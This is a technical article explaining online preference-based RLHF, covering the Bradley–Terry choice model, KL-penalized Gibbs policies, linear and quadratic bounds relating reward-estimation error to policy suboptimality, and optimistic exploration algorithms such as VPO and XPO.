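# How exploration strategies affect learned policy error in online preference-based RLHF

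## Learning from comparisons while collecting them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A statistical model converts these choices into a numerical reward, and further training makes high-reward answers more likely. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, say the method was central to InstructGPT and ChatGPT. They describe most implementations as offline, meaning that developers collect the comparisons once, from fixed models, and fit the reward to that set.

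The weakness of offline RLHF is its limited coverage. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) points out that no finite set of comparisons spans the space of prompts and answers. A fitted reward often performs poorly on answers unlike those in the data, and training against the reward pushes the model towards such answers. Online RLHF collects new comparisons during training, with answers that the learner chooses. An exploration strategy is a rule for choosing which two answers a person sees next. Its effect on the final model depends on how accurately the comparisons determine the reward and how strongly the model's behaviour reacts to the errors that remain.

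### One round

The theory treats a language model as a policy, a rule that assigns each possible answer a probability given the prompt. The reference policy is the model as it stood before preference training. One round of online RLHF, roughly as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, lay it out, goes like this:

1. A prompt $x$ arrives at random from some distribution of prompts.
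2. The learner draws two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$.
3. A person picks the better one.
4. The learner refits its reward estimate to all comparisons so far.
5. The learner computes a new policy from the new estimate.

Real systems alternate between collecting a batch of comparisons and learning from it. Xiong and colleagues report that the developers of Claude and LLaMA 2 typically repeated this loop about once a week, with crowdworkers talking to the newest model. The LLaMA 2 team started with 1.5 million open-source comparison pairs and kept using them throughout. The policies that supply the answers stay fixed within a batch, so a poor choice affects every comparison in it.

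### The Bradley–Terry model

Step 4 needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two true rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The S-shaped function σ is the sigmoid. One way to derive the formula is to assume that the person perceives each answer's true reward plus some random noise, and picks the answer that seems better. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the result is the sigmoid, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes. This fixes the scale of the rewards, so a difference of 1 means the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that the person picks the answer with the higher reward. The learner estimates the rewards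 by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the reward function $\hat r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable.

Rewards of 0 and 1 for two answers predict the same choices as rewards of 100 and 101. Adding any amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt does not change the predicted choices, so no number of comparisons can determine $c(x)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two such reward functions equivalent and show that they also lead to the same best policy, so the ambiguity is harmless for most purposes.

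Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the absolute level of reward, which causes trouble for a learner that deliberately favours reward estimates under which some policy has a high value. Such a learner could add a million to every reward for a prompt, fit the data equally well, and wrongly conclude that it had found a very good policy. Chen and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to subtract the average reward of a chosen calibration policy so that this policy's average becomes zero.

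The model can also be wrong. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also study a more general model that gives each pair of answers its own preference probability, without assuming an underlying reward. This allows for people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward function can reproduce.

### How much one comparison teaches

If the better answer wins almost every time, another win adds little information about the reward difference $z$. The Fisher information that one choice carries about $z$ is the slope of the sigmoid, $\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses this identity in its analysis of pairwise comparisons. After $n$ comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is about $1/\sqrt{n\,\sigma'(z)}$.

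| True reward difference | Better answer wins | Slope of the sigmoid | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | about 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | about 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | about 15,000 |

The last row requires so many comparisons because the worse answer rarely wins when the difference is large. At a difference of 5, it wins about once in 150 comparisons, and only those wins distinguish a difference of 5 from one of 6 or 7. Fifteen thousand comparisons contain about a hundred of them.

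Much of the theory rules out this problem by assumption. Wu and colleagues confine true rewards to the interval from 0 to 1, as does *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026). This keeps the slope from falling below 0.197, but it also implies that the worst possible answer beats the best one at least 27% of the time, which is hard to believe when one is gibberish and the other is competent. Li and Yan allow a wider range and point out that if one of the two answers always comes from a policy that gives very poor answers, the other nearly always wins and the label carries little information.

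The slope is only half of the matter, though. Suppose the reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle$, where φ lists measurable features of an answer and θ holds the unknown weights. The information that one comparison carries about θ is then

$$\sigma'(z)\,\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)^{\top}.$$

Comparing two answers with identical features yields no information about θ, even though they sit at the steepest point of the sigmoid, because the person picks each with probability 1/2 whatever θ is. With a single unknown weight, the most informative pair has a reward difference of about 2.4, where the better answer wins about 92% of the time. So it is a bad rule to compare either the closest pairs or the most different ones.

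Xiong and colleagues measure uncertainty from the feature differences alone. The sigmoid's slope enters their bounds separately, through a worst-case constant $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{B}+e^{-B})$, which is the slope at $B$, their limit on the length of θ. Their confidence bounds widen roughly as $1/\gamma$. This is safe, but it treats every comparison as if it were as uninformative as the least informative one.

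### The penalty and the Gibbs policy

Step 5 turns a reward into a policy. Simply maximising the estimated reward would drive the policy to a single top-scoring answer per prompt, and quite possibly to one whose score is a mistake. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

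KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two policies give to an answer. It is one member of a larger family, the f-divergences, any of which could serve as the penalty. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and η = 1/β is its inverse. The best policy for a given reward is the Gibbs policy,

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\, r(x,y)\big)}{Z(x)},$$

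where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. Only the second term depends on π, and it vanishes exactly when π is the Gibbs policy.

Small values of β make this reweighting much stronger. If two answers are equally probable under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, a person would pick the better one 52.5% of the time. The Gibbs policy favours it by odds of 1.1 to 1 with β = 1, and by about 148 to 1 with β = 0.02. Li and Yan cite 0.01 to 0.02 as the best-performing range for InstructGPT, so β = 0.02 is the realistic case, at least if the rewards are on a comparable scale.

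Notation for the penalty differs between papers. Both papers by Wu and colleagues write η for the inverse of the penalty strength, as above, while Xiong and colleagues write η for the penalty strength itself. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a larger β means the policy moves more. Throughout, β stands for the strength of the penalty and η for 1/β, whatever the original notation.

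Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, solves the Gibbs formula for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer, which is infeasible for text. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Substituting what remains into the likelihood gives a loss that involves only the policy. For a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, the loss is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\big)$. Minimising it fits reward and policy together without a separate reward model, because the reward estimate is implicit in the log-ratio.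 The original method uses a fixed set of comparisons. Online versions, called iterative DPO, repeat it as new comparisons come in, which merges steps 4 and 5 of the loop.

### Three measures of error

The reward-estimation error is the difference between the estimated and the true reward, after removing any constant that depends only on the prompt. A convenient way to remove the constant is to compare differences with differences. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) uses the average of

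$$\Big(\big[r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big]-\big[\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

with $y_2$ drawn from the reference policy and $y_1$ from a Gibbs policy. Any such average depends on the distribution of the answers that go into it. The same estimate can look excellent on typical answers from the reference policy and dreadful on the answers that a trained policy gives.

The suboptimality gap, $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$, is how much lower the learned policy $\hat\pi$'s true value is than that of the best attainable policy $\pi^*$, including the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. By the algebra above, it equals β times the average KL divergence from $\hat\pi$ to $\pi^*$. A policy can earn more reward than $\pi^*$ before the penalty and still have a positive gap because it is too far from the reference policy.

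Regret adds up the gaps of all the policies in use during learning:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big].$$

Regret and final policy error can rank strategies in opposite orders. For example, over 1,000 rounds, one learner might spend the first 100 on unusual, informative answers, with a gap from the optimum of 0.5 per round, and then settle at a gap of 0.001, for a total regret of about 51. A second learner that never experiments and stays at a gap of 0.02 would have a regret of only 20, but its final policy would be twenty times further from the optimum. Which measure matters depends on whether people use the intermediate policies or only the final one.

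Reward error can also be large without widening the gap. An estimate may be far off about nonsense answers, provided it still rates them low enough that the policy practically never gives them. A strategy that uses comparisons to correct those ratings improves the reward estimate but leaves the policy unchanged.

A bound on regret also limits the gap, because a policy picked at random from the $T$ rounds has an average gap of Regret$(T)/T$. A small final gap does not limit regret, since the earlier rounds could have added any amount of it. This difference matters when reading Wu and colleagues' 2026 paper, which proves a regret bound for one of its two strategies and a bound on the final gap for the other.

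Each round uses two answers, but regret often counts only one of them. Xiong and colleagues use a main agent and an "enhancer", which supplies the second answer, and count only the main agent's regret. The 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues likewise counts the learned policy and leaves out the reference policy that supplies the other answer. Regret measured this way omits any loss in quality from exploring with the second answer, even though someone still has to read it.

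### How strategies pick the two answers

| Strategy | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | From the Gibbs policy of the current reward estimate, with no bonus | From the same policy, or from the previous round's |
| Optimistic | From the Gibbs policy of an estimate raised where the data leave it uncertain | From the same policy, or from the previous round's |
| One answer from the reference policy | From the current policy | From the reference policy |
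| Selection from a pool | The best of several candidates | The worst of the same candidates |
| Sampling by sensitivity | From a distribution that favours answers whose probability reacts strongly to a change in the reward, in some rounds tilted towards high estimated reward | From the same distribution, in those rounds tilted towards low estimated reward |

The name "greedy" is slightly misleading, because even greedy sampling tries a variety of answers. A Gibbs policy gives some probability to every answer the reference policy can produce. Optimistic methods deliberately add to that variety. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents the general method as a bonus term with an adjustable weight. The methods differ in where the second answer comes from. Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), the algorithm that Chen and colleagues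 analyse, draws both answers from the current policy, whereas Li and Yan draw one from the current policy and one from the previous policy.

The rows overlap because some labels describe how the learner forms its policy and others describe where the second answer comes from. The greedy algorithm in Wu and colleagues' 2025 paper takes its second answer from the reference policy, so it belongs in two rows. An experiment that compares "greedy" with "optimistic" may therefore change the bonus, the source of the second answer, or both.

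Selection from a pool is the most intuitive of the five and has the least theory behind it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) describes an earlier system that generated eight answers per prompt and paired the best with the worst, and calls this a heuristic. Best-against-worst pairs differ a lot in their features, which helps, but they tend towards the flat part of the sigmoid. The method also requires generating eight answers for every label instead of two.

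## How an error in the reward becomes an error in the policy

The learner estimates the reward from the comparisons, and its estimate $\hat r$ differs somewhat from the true reward $r^*$ whatever rule picks the two answers. Let $\Delta(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$ be the error on one answer. The learner computes the best policy $\hat\pi$ for $\hat r$, but the true value of that policy depends on $r^*$. The resulting loss in value depends on the strength of the penalty and on which answers the error affects.

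### Without a penalty

Take β = 0 first, so that the learner simply maximises the estimated reward. With $r(\pi)$ for the average reward of a policy, the gap splits into three parts:

$$r^*(\pi^*) - r^*(\hat\pi) = \big[r^*(\pi^*) - \hat r(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat r(\pi^*) - \hat r(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat r(\hat\pi) - r^*(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest estimated reward. Neither of the other brackets can exceed the largest error on any answer, $\varepsilon = \max|\Delta|$, so the gap is at most $2\varepsilon$. No better bound of this kind exists. If two answers differ by just under $2\varepsilon$ in true reward, an estimate that is $\varepsilon$ too low for the better one and $\varepsilon$ too high for the worse one reverses their order. The learned policy then picks the worse answer, and the gap is just under $2\varepsilon$.

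The same argument works with a penalty, because the two terms for each policy's penalty have opposite signs and cancel. This linear bound therefore holds for every β.

No one can measure the largest error over all possible text answers. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) review how earlier work, including that of Xiong and colleagues, replaced it with an average. If no policy can raise an answer's probability to more than $C$ times its probability under the reference policy, the gap is at most $2C$ times the mean absolute error under the reference policy. With $n$ samples, that error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the gap takes four times as much data.

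### With the penalty

The penalty makes the dependence on small errors much weaker. The derivation starts from the identity that followed from the Gibbs formula, with β written as 1/η:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the identity for any policy π with a finite penalty, not only for Gibbs policies. The identity therefore also covers the loss from training that stops before reaching the best policy for the estimated reward.

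The next step brings in the reward error by moving gradually from the truth to the estimate. Let $r_s = r^* + s\Delta$, and let $\pi_s$ be its Gibbs policy, so that $\pi_0$ is optimal and $\pi_1$ is the learned policy. For a single prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi^*) = \eta s\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[\Delta] - \log\frac{Z_s}{Z_0}.$$

Now differentiate in $s$. The derivative of $\log Z_s$ is $\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[\Delta]$, which cancels against part of the first term. The derivative of $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[\Delta]$ is $\eta\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\Delta)$. What remains is $\eta^2 s\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\Delta)$, and integrating it and dividing by η gives an exact formula for the gap:

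$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\int_0^1 s\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\Delta)\,ds.$$

The weights $s$ integrate to one half, so the gap is η/2 times an average of the error's variance along the path. A variance never exceeds a mean square. Hence some policy $\pi_s$ on the path satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_s}\big[\Delta(x,y)^2\big].$$

This quadratic bound goes back to a 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues. They use the mean value theorem instead of the integral, which gives the variance at one intermediate point, multiplied by η and by a number γ between 0 and 1. The equality in their lemma omits the γ that appears in the proof, but the inequality holds either way. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* starts its regret proof from the same bound.

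The gap depends on the square of the reward error because the penalized objective is smooth near its maximum. A small reward error changes the optimal policy only slightly, and a slight change in the policy barely lowers the objective. Without a penalty, the best policy switches abruptly from one answer to another when their estimated rewards change order. Since squared errors shrink like $1/n$, the gap with the penalty shrinks like $\eta/n$, and halving it takes only twice as much data. For very small errors, all the policies on the path are nearly $\pi^*$, and the gap is about $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(\Delta)$, the form used in large-sample analysis.

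The variance is also the more natural quantity because it stays the same when a constant is added to every reward for a prompt. The mean square does change, so the quadratic bound can be very large even when the estimate is wrong only by such a constant.

### Where the quadratic bound stops helping

If no error exceeds ε, the linear bound is $2\varepsilon$ and the quadratic bound is at most $\eta\varepsilon^2$. The two are equal at $\varepsilon = 2/\eta$, and the quadratic bound is worse above that. At β = 0.02 they are equal at ε = 0.04, and a reward difference of that size means that a person picks the better answer 51% of the time. Measuring the reward difference of one closely matched pair to a standard error of 0.04 takes about 2,500 comparisons. A real learner shares information across prompts, so it may not need that many, but the number suggests that the quadratic bound helps only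 over a small range of errors at realistic penalties.

A case with two answers has both regimes in one formula. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer probability 1/2, the true rewards differ by $D$, and the estimate has them exactly the wrong way round, so that each answer is off by $D$. The identity then gives a gap of

$$D\tanh\!\left(\frac{\eta D}{2}\right).$$

The policy error is about $\eta D^2/2$ when the reward error $D$ is small, and about $D$ when it is large. With β = 0.02, a reward error of 0.01 gives a policy error of 0.0025, while a reward error of 0.1 gives 0.099, about forty times as much. Raising the reward error another tenfold, to 1, increases the policy error only about tenfold.

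Zhao and colleagues also prove that no learner can avoid this change of regime. In their construction there are $M$ prompts with two answers each, and one answer is better by a small amount $c$. Finding out which one takes on the order of $1/c^2$ samples per prompt. A learner that doesn't find out has a gap on the order of $\eta c^2$ if $c$ is well below $1/\eta$, and on the order of $c$ if it is well above. To guarantee a gap of at most $g$, a learner therefore needs on the order of $M\eta/g$ or $M/g^2$ samples, whichever is smaller, and the first is smaller only when $g < 1/\eta$. The result holds for both numerical scores and comparisons. So regularisation reduces the number of samples needed only when the target gap is below about β, which would be 0.02 in the realistic case.

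### Equal errors with unequal costs

In this example, one prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 0.8 and 0. The reference policy is uniform and η = 5. The optimal policy gives A with probability 72.7%, B with 26.8% and C with 0.5%. Each row below shows the effect of an error of 0.3, computed from the identity.

| Error in the estimate | Learned probabilities of A, B, C | Gap |
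|---|---|---|
| C overrated by 0.3 | 71.5%, 26.3%, 2.2% | 0.0031 |
| C underrated by 0.3 | 73.0%, 26.9%, 0.1% | 0.0004 |
| A underrated by 0.3 | 37.3%, 61.5%, 1.1% | 0.0546 |
| A overrated by 0.3 | 92.3%, 7.6%, 0.1% | 0.0244 |
| B overrated by 0.3 | 37.7%, 62.1%, 0.3% | 0.0546 |
| A and B both underrated by 0.3 | 71.5%, 26.3%, 2.2% | 0.0031 |

Underrating A harms the policy almost eighteen times as much as overrating C. But a test on pairs from the reference policy would not distinguish these estimates, because the mean squared error in the reward difference is 0.04 in every row.

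The exact formula explains the spread. If the estimate is wrong by $h$ on a single answer, the variance of the error is $h^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy gives that answer. For a given $h$, the variance is largest at $p = 1/2$, so misjudging an answer does the most harm when the policy gives it about half the time. When the estimate overrates C, $p$ only rises from 0.005 to 0.022 along the path, so the variance stays tiny. When the estimate underrates A, $p$ falls from 0.73 to 0.37, passing through the maximum at 1/2.

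The harm also depends on whether the error changes the relative rewards of likely answers. Underrating A does the same harm as overrating B, to three digits, because both errors put B ahead of A by 0.1 and the policy hardly ever gives C. Underrating both good answers, A and B, by the same amount does very little harm because their relative rewards stay the same. It has exactly the same effect as overrating C by that amount, since the two estimates differ only by a constant.

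The sign of the error also matters. Overrating C does seven times as much harm as underrating it, because the policy gives C more often as its estimated reward rises, which increases the effect of the error. However, an online learner will see an overrated answer more often and has a chance to correct its estimate, whereas an underrated answer rarely comes up again.

### Accuracy under an unknown policy

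To use the quadratic bound, the learner needs small errors under a policy $\pi_s$ that lies between the learned policy and the optimal one, and small errors on the data it has are not enough. The learner can't sample from $\pi_s$, because computing $\pi_s$ requires knowing the true reward.

Suppose the reference policy gives one particular bad answer once in a million times. The true reward is 0 for the bad answer and 0.5 for every other answer. The estimated reward is correct except that it assigns 1 to the bad answer, so its mean squared error under the reference policy is one millionth. Ten thousand samples from that policy would contain the bad answer with a probability of about 1%, so the learner will probably have no evidence of the error. With β = 0.02, the learned policy still gives the bad answer more than 99.99% of the time, and the gap is 0.78. With β = 1, the same estimate produces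 a gap of less than one millionth.

The change happens at about β = 0.036. An answer with reference probability $p$ starts to dominate the policy's output roughly when η times its apparent advantage in reward exceeds $\log(1/p)$, which is 13.8 when $p$ is one in a million. Low training error therefore guarantees a small gap only if something also limits how much the policy can change the probability of answers missing from the training data. A strong penalty can provide that limit, and so can a reference policy whose bad answers are all common enough to appear in the data.

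One way to relate the two distributions is to use a worst-case bound on the ratio of their probabilities. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probabilities that two Gibbs policies assign to an answer differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* uses this factor to convert errors under the policies that collected the data into errors under $\pi_s$. The factor is about 22,000 at η = 5 and about $10^{43}$ at η = 50, where the resulting bound is of no practical use.

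Zhao and colleagues avoid the exponential factor by sampling in two stages:

1. The learner compares pairs from the reference policy until every reward error, after removing prompt-only constants, is below $1/\eta$. It fits a reward and computes the Gibbs policy.
2. It compares pairs from that intermediate policy, refits the reward to all the data, and computes the final policy.

After the first stage, the intermediate policy and any $\pi_s$ assign an answer probabilities that differ by a factor of at most $e^4$ (about 55), whatever η is. Errors that are small on average under the intermediate policy are therefore also small on average under $\pi_s$, as the quadratic bound requires, and the number of comparisons in the second stage grows only like $\eta/g$ for a target gap $g$.

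The first stage can require many comparisons, on the order of $\eta^2D^2$, where $D^2$ is the largest possible ratio between the squared error on a single answer and the mean squared error under the reference policy. If the class of reward functions is flexible enough to be wrong about one answer and right about all others, $D^2$ is on the order of $1/p$, where $p$ is the rarest answer's probability under the reference policy. In the one-in-a-million case at $\eta = 50$, the first stage takes on the order of a billion comparisons. For linear rewards with $d$ features, a well-chosen reference policy can bring $D^2$ down to the order of $d$, so the scheme is much more plausible when feedback on common answers also determines the rewards of rare ones.

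The difficulty also disappears if the estimate never falls below the truth. In that case, Hong and colleagues show, the mean squared error can only grow along the path towards the learned policy, which gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\hat\pi}\big[\Delta(x,y)^2\big].$$

The average is now over the learner's own policy, from which it can sample, and this is what optimistic exploration exploits.

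### When no reward function in the class is right

The identity and both bounds don't depend on where $\hat r$ came from. They hold even if the learner chooses from a class of reward functions that doesn't contain the true one, but then we can't expect more data to drive the error to zero.

Hong and colleagues analyze this misfit for a learner that receives noisy numerical scores. They define ζ as the largest error on any prompt and answer that remains when the learner picks the best function in the class. Their algorithm adds ζ to its exploration bonus so that the estimate stays above the truth despite the misfit. The regret bound over $T$ rounds has a learning term that grows only logarithmically for well-behaved classes, and a misfit term of order $\eta T\zeta^2$ that grows linearly with $T$. The guarantee on average regret per round therefore can't fall below the order of $\eta\zeta^2$.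 Ignoring constants, this is 0.005 at η = 50 and ζ = 0.01, and 0.5, or half the reward range, at the same η and ζ = 0.1.

This guarantee is probably too pessimistic in one respect and too optimistic in others. Because ζ is a worst case over all answers, a misfit on a nonsense answer counts as much as a misfit on the best answer, although the three-answer example shows that the two can affect the policy very differently. The algorithm also has to know ζ in advance or search over guesses for it. The analysis doesn't cover comparisons or heavy-tailed errors, where a few answers have enormous errors. Hong and colleagues point to recent work suggesting that a KL penalty may fail to protect the policy when errors are heavy-tailed.

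With a misspecified class, the choice of comparisons acquires a second role: it determines which wrong reward function the learner ends up with. Take the three answers again, and suppose that the learner can only represent rewards proportional to length, $\hat r = \theta \times \text{length}$, with lengths of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. No θ reproduces the true rewards. Even with unlimited data, maximum likelihood gives a different answer for each way of collecting it:

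| Pairs compared | Fitted θ | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A with B only | −0.20 | 0.58 |
| A with C only | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| All three pairs equally often | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| None: the best θ for the policy | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Comparing only A with B, the two best answers, gives the worst result. The learner correctly learns that A beats B, but its reward class can express this only by penalising length, so the learned policy gives C, the shortest and worst answer, two thirds of the time. Concentrating comparisons on the most promising answers would be sensible if the class contained the true reward.

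*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies such limits in general, including with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It compares two-stage RLHF, which fits a separate reward model, with DPO. If the reward class doesn't contain the true reward function but the policy class contains the optimal policy, DPO finds that policy, but two-stage RLHF can learn a worse one. If the two classes are equally limited, meaning that each reward function in one corresponds to a policy in the other, RLHF and offline DPO reach the same value. The paper also constructs an environment in which online DPO does better than both, because it can fit the reward to its current policy's answers. This example doesn't establish how often online sampling helps or by how much.

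Better sampling doesn't fix every kind of misfit. When the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class doesn't contain the optimal policy, two-stage RLHF still finds the best available policy, but DPO can miss it. Shi and colleagues construct an example in which online DPO, with a sampler designed to follow the true objective, reaches the same value as offline DPO. They argue that this kind of misfit is the more likely one for language models of a given size, because a policy that writes one token at a time has to encode how each token affects the reward of everything that may follow, while a reward model only has to score the finished answer.

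## Regret guarantees for optimistic exploration

An optimistic learner overrates the answers that its data cover poorly and then acts on the inflated estimate. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* gives the usual argument for optimism. Either the high estimate is right and the learner has found a good answer, or it is wrong and the next comparisons help correct it. Comparisons measure only differences in reward, so the learner can't attach a bonus to each answer separately, as it could with numerical scores.

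### Uncertainty about a difference

If every answer to a French prompt is in French, and the reward model has a weight for French text, that weight cancels out of every comparison between two such answers, so the learner can't estimate it. A bonus for single answers would stay large for French prompts however many comparisons people made, and it would be useless because it would raise all the answers equally. A bonus for pairs avoids this because the two answers don't differ in that feature.

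Wu and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, define the uncertainty of a pair by looking for two candidate reward functions $R$ and $R'$ that disagree about it. Let $D(x,y,y')$ be the reward difference between $y$ and $y'$ under $R$, minus the same difference under $R'$. Then

$$U_t(x,y,y') = \sup_{R,R'}\frac{|D(x,y,y')|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_{i\le t}D(x_i,y_i,y_i')^2}},$$

where the sum runs over past comparisons and λ is a small positive constant. The uncertainty is large if two candidates can nearly agree on all the old pairs and still disagree on the new one.

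For linear rewards, $U_t$ is at most $\sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1}\psi}$, where $\psi=\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')$ is the difference in features and the matrix $V_t=\lambda I+\sum_i\psi_i\psi_i^\top$ records how much past comparisons varied in each direction. This bound is the length of the feature difference, measured so that well-covered directions count for less. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the learner has seen 100 comparisons of answers that differ by one unit of politeness and 4 of answers that differ by one unit of detail. Another politeness pair then has length $1/\sqrt{101}\approx0.10$, and another detail pair has length $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$.

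The bonus is this length times a confidence width $w$, and it bounds the error in the reward difference. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives a width for comparisons that includes a worst-case factor for the sigmoid's slope, as Xiong and colleagues' bounds do. This factor can be as large as $4e^{S}$, where $S$ is the limit on the length of the weight vector θ.

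### Acting on the bonus

Xiong and colleagues leave the estimated reward unchanged and explore only through the second answer. Their main policy is the Gibbs policy of the current estimate. The second answer comes from the enhancer, a policy whose average features differ from the main policy's as much as possible, measured by the matrix above, while staying close to the main policy. Finding such a policy exactly is impractical for a language model, so their implementation uses variants of the main policy.

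Wu and colleagues add the bonus to the reward. The bonus $b_t(x,y,y')$ is defined on pairs of answers, but a Gibbs policy requires one value per answer, so they average the bonus over answers $y'$ from the current policy $\pi_t$. The Gibbs policy for the reward plus this average becomes $\pi_{t+1}$. In the next round, the learner draws one answer from $\pi_{t+1}$ and the other from $\pi_t$, matching the pairs used in the average. This method is computationally demanding because each round requires a search over pairs of reward functions to find $U_t$.

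### Optimism without an uncertainty estimate

VPO avoids that search. It fits the reward to the comparisons but favours reward functions under which some policy would do well:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\big\{\ell(r)-\alpha J^*(r)\big\}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices, and α sets the strength of the optimism. $J^*(r)$ is the best attainable value if $r$ were the true reward, after subtracting the calibration policy's average reward. Since $\hat r$ does at least as well as $r^*$ on this objective,

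$$J^*(r^*)-J^*(\hat r)\le\frac{\ell(r^*)-\ell(\hat r)}{\alpha}.$$

The estimated reward function can understate the best policy's value only to the extent that it fits the data better than the true reward function does. With $N$ candidate reward functions, this advantage in fit is at most about $\log N$ with high probability.

The value term looks expensive to compute, but the Gibbs formula simplifies it. Taking logarithms of that formula and averaging over answers from the calibration policy gives

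$$J^*(r)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Chen and colleagues show that VPO amounts to DPO with one extra term, which lowers the probability of answers typical of a calibration policy that stays fixed throughout training.

XPO, the algorithm in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, draws one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy. Its bonus lowers the probability of reference answers already drawn, so the reference policy also serves as the calibration policy. According to the paper, drawing both answers from the current policy can cause too little exploration at small β, even if the reference policy covers the good answers. Any fixed policy, or an equal mixture of all past policies, can replace the reference policy as the source of the second answer.

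A third algorithm, SELM, appeared in the same week as XPO. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* describes SELM's bonus as similar to XPO's and notes that SELM came without a guarantee on the number of comparisons it needs.

The calibration policy determines which answers the bonus favours. For a single prompt, the derivative of $J^*(r)$ with respect to the estimated reward of an answer $y$ is $\pi_r(y\mid x)-\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}(y\mid x)$. The bonus therefore raises the estimated reward of answers that $\pi_r$ gives more often than the calibration policy does, and lowers it for answers that $\pi_r$ gives less often.

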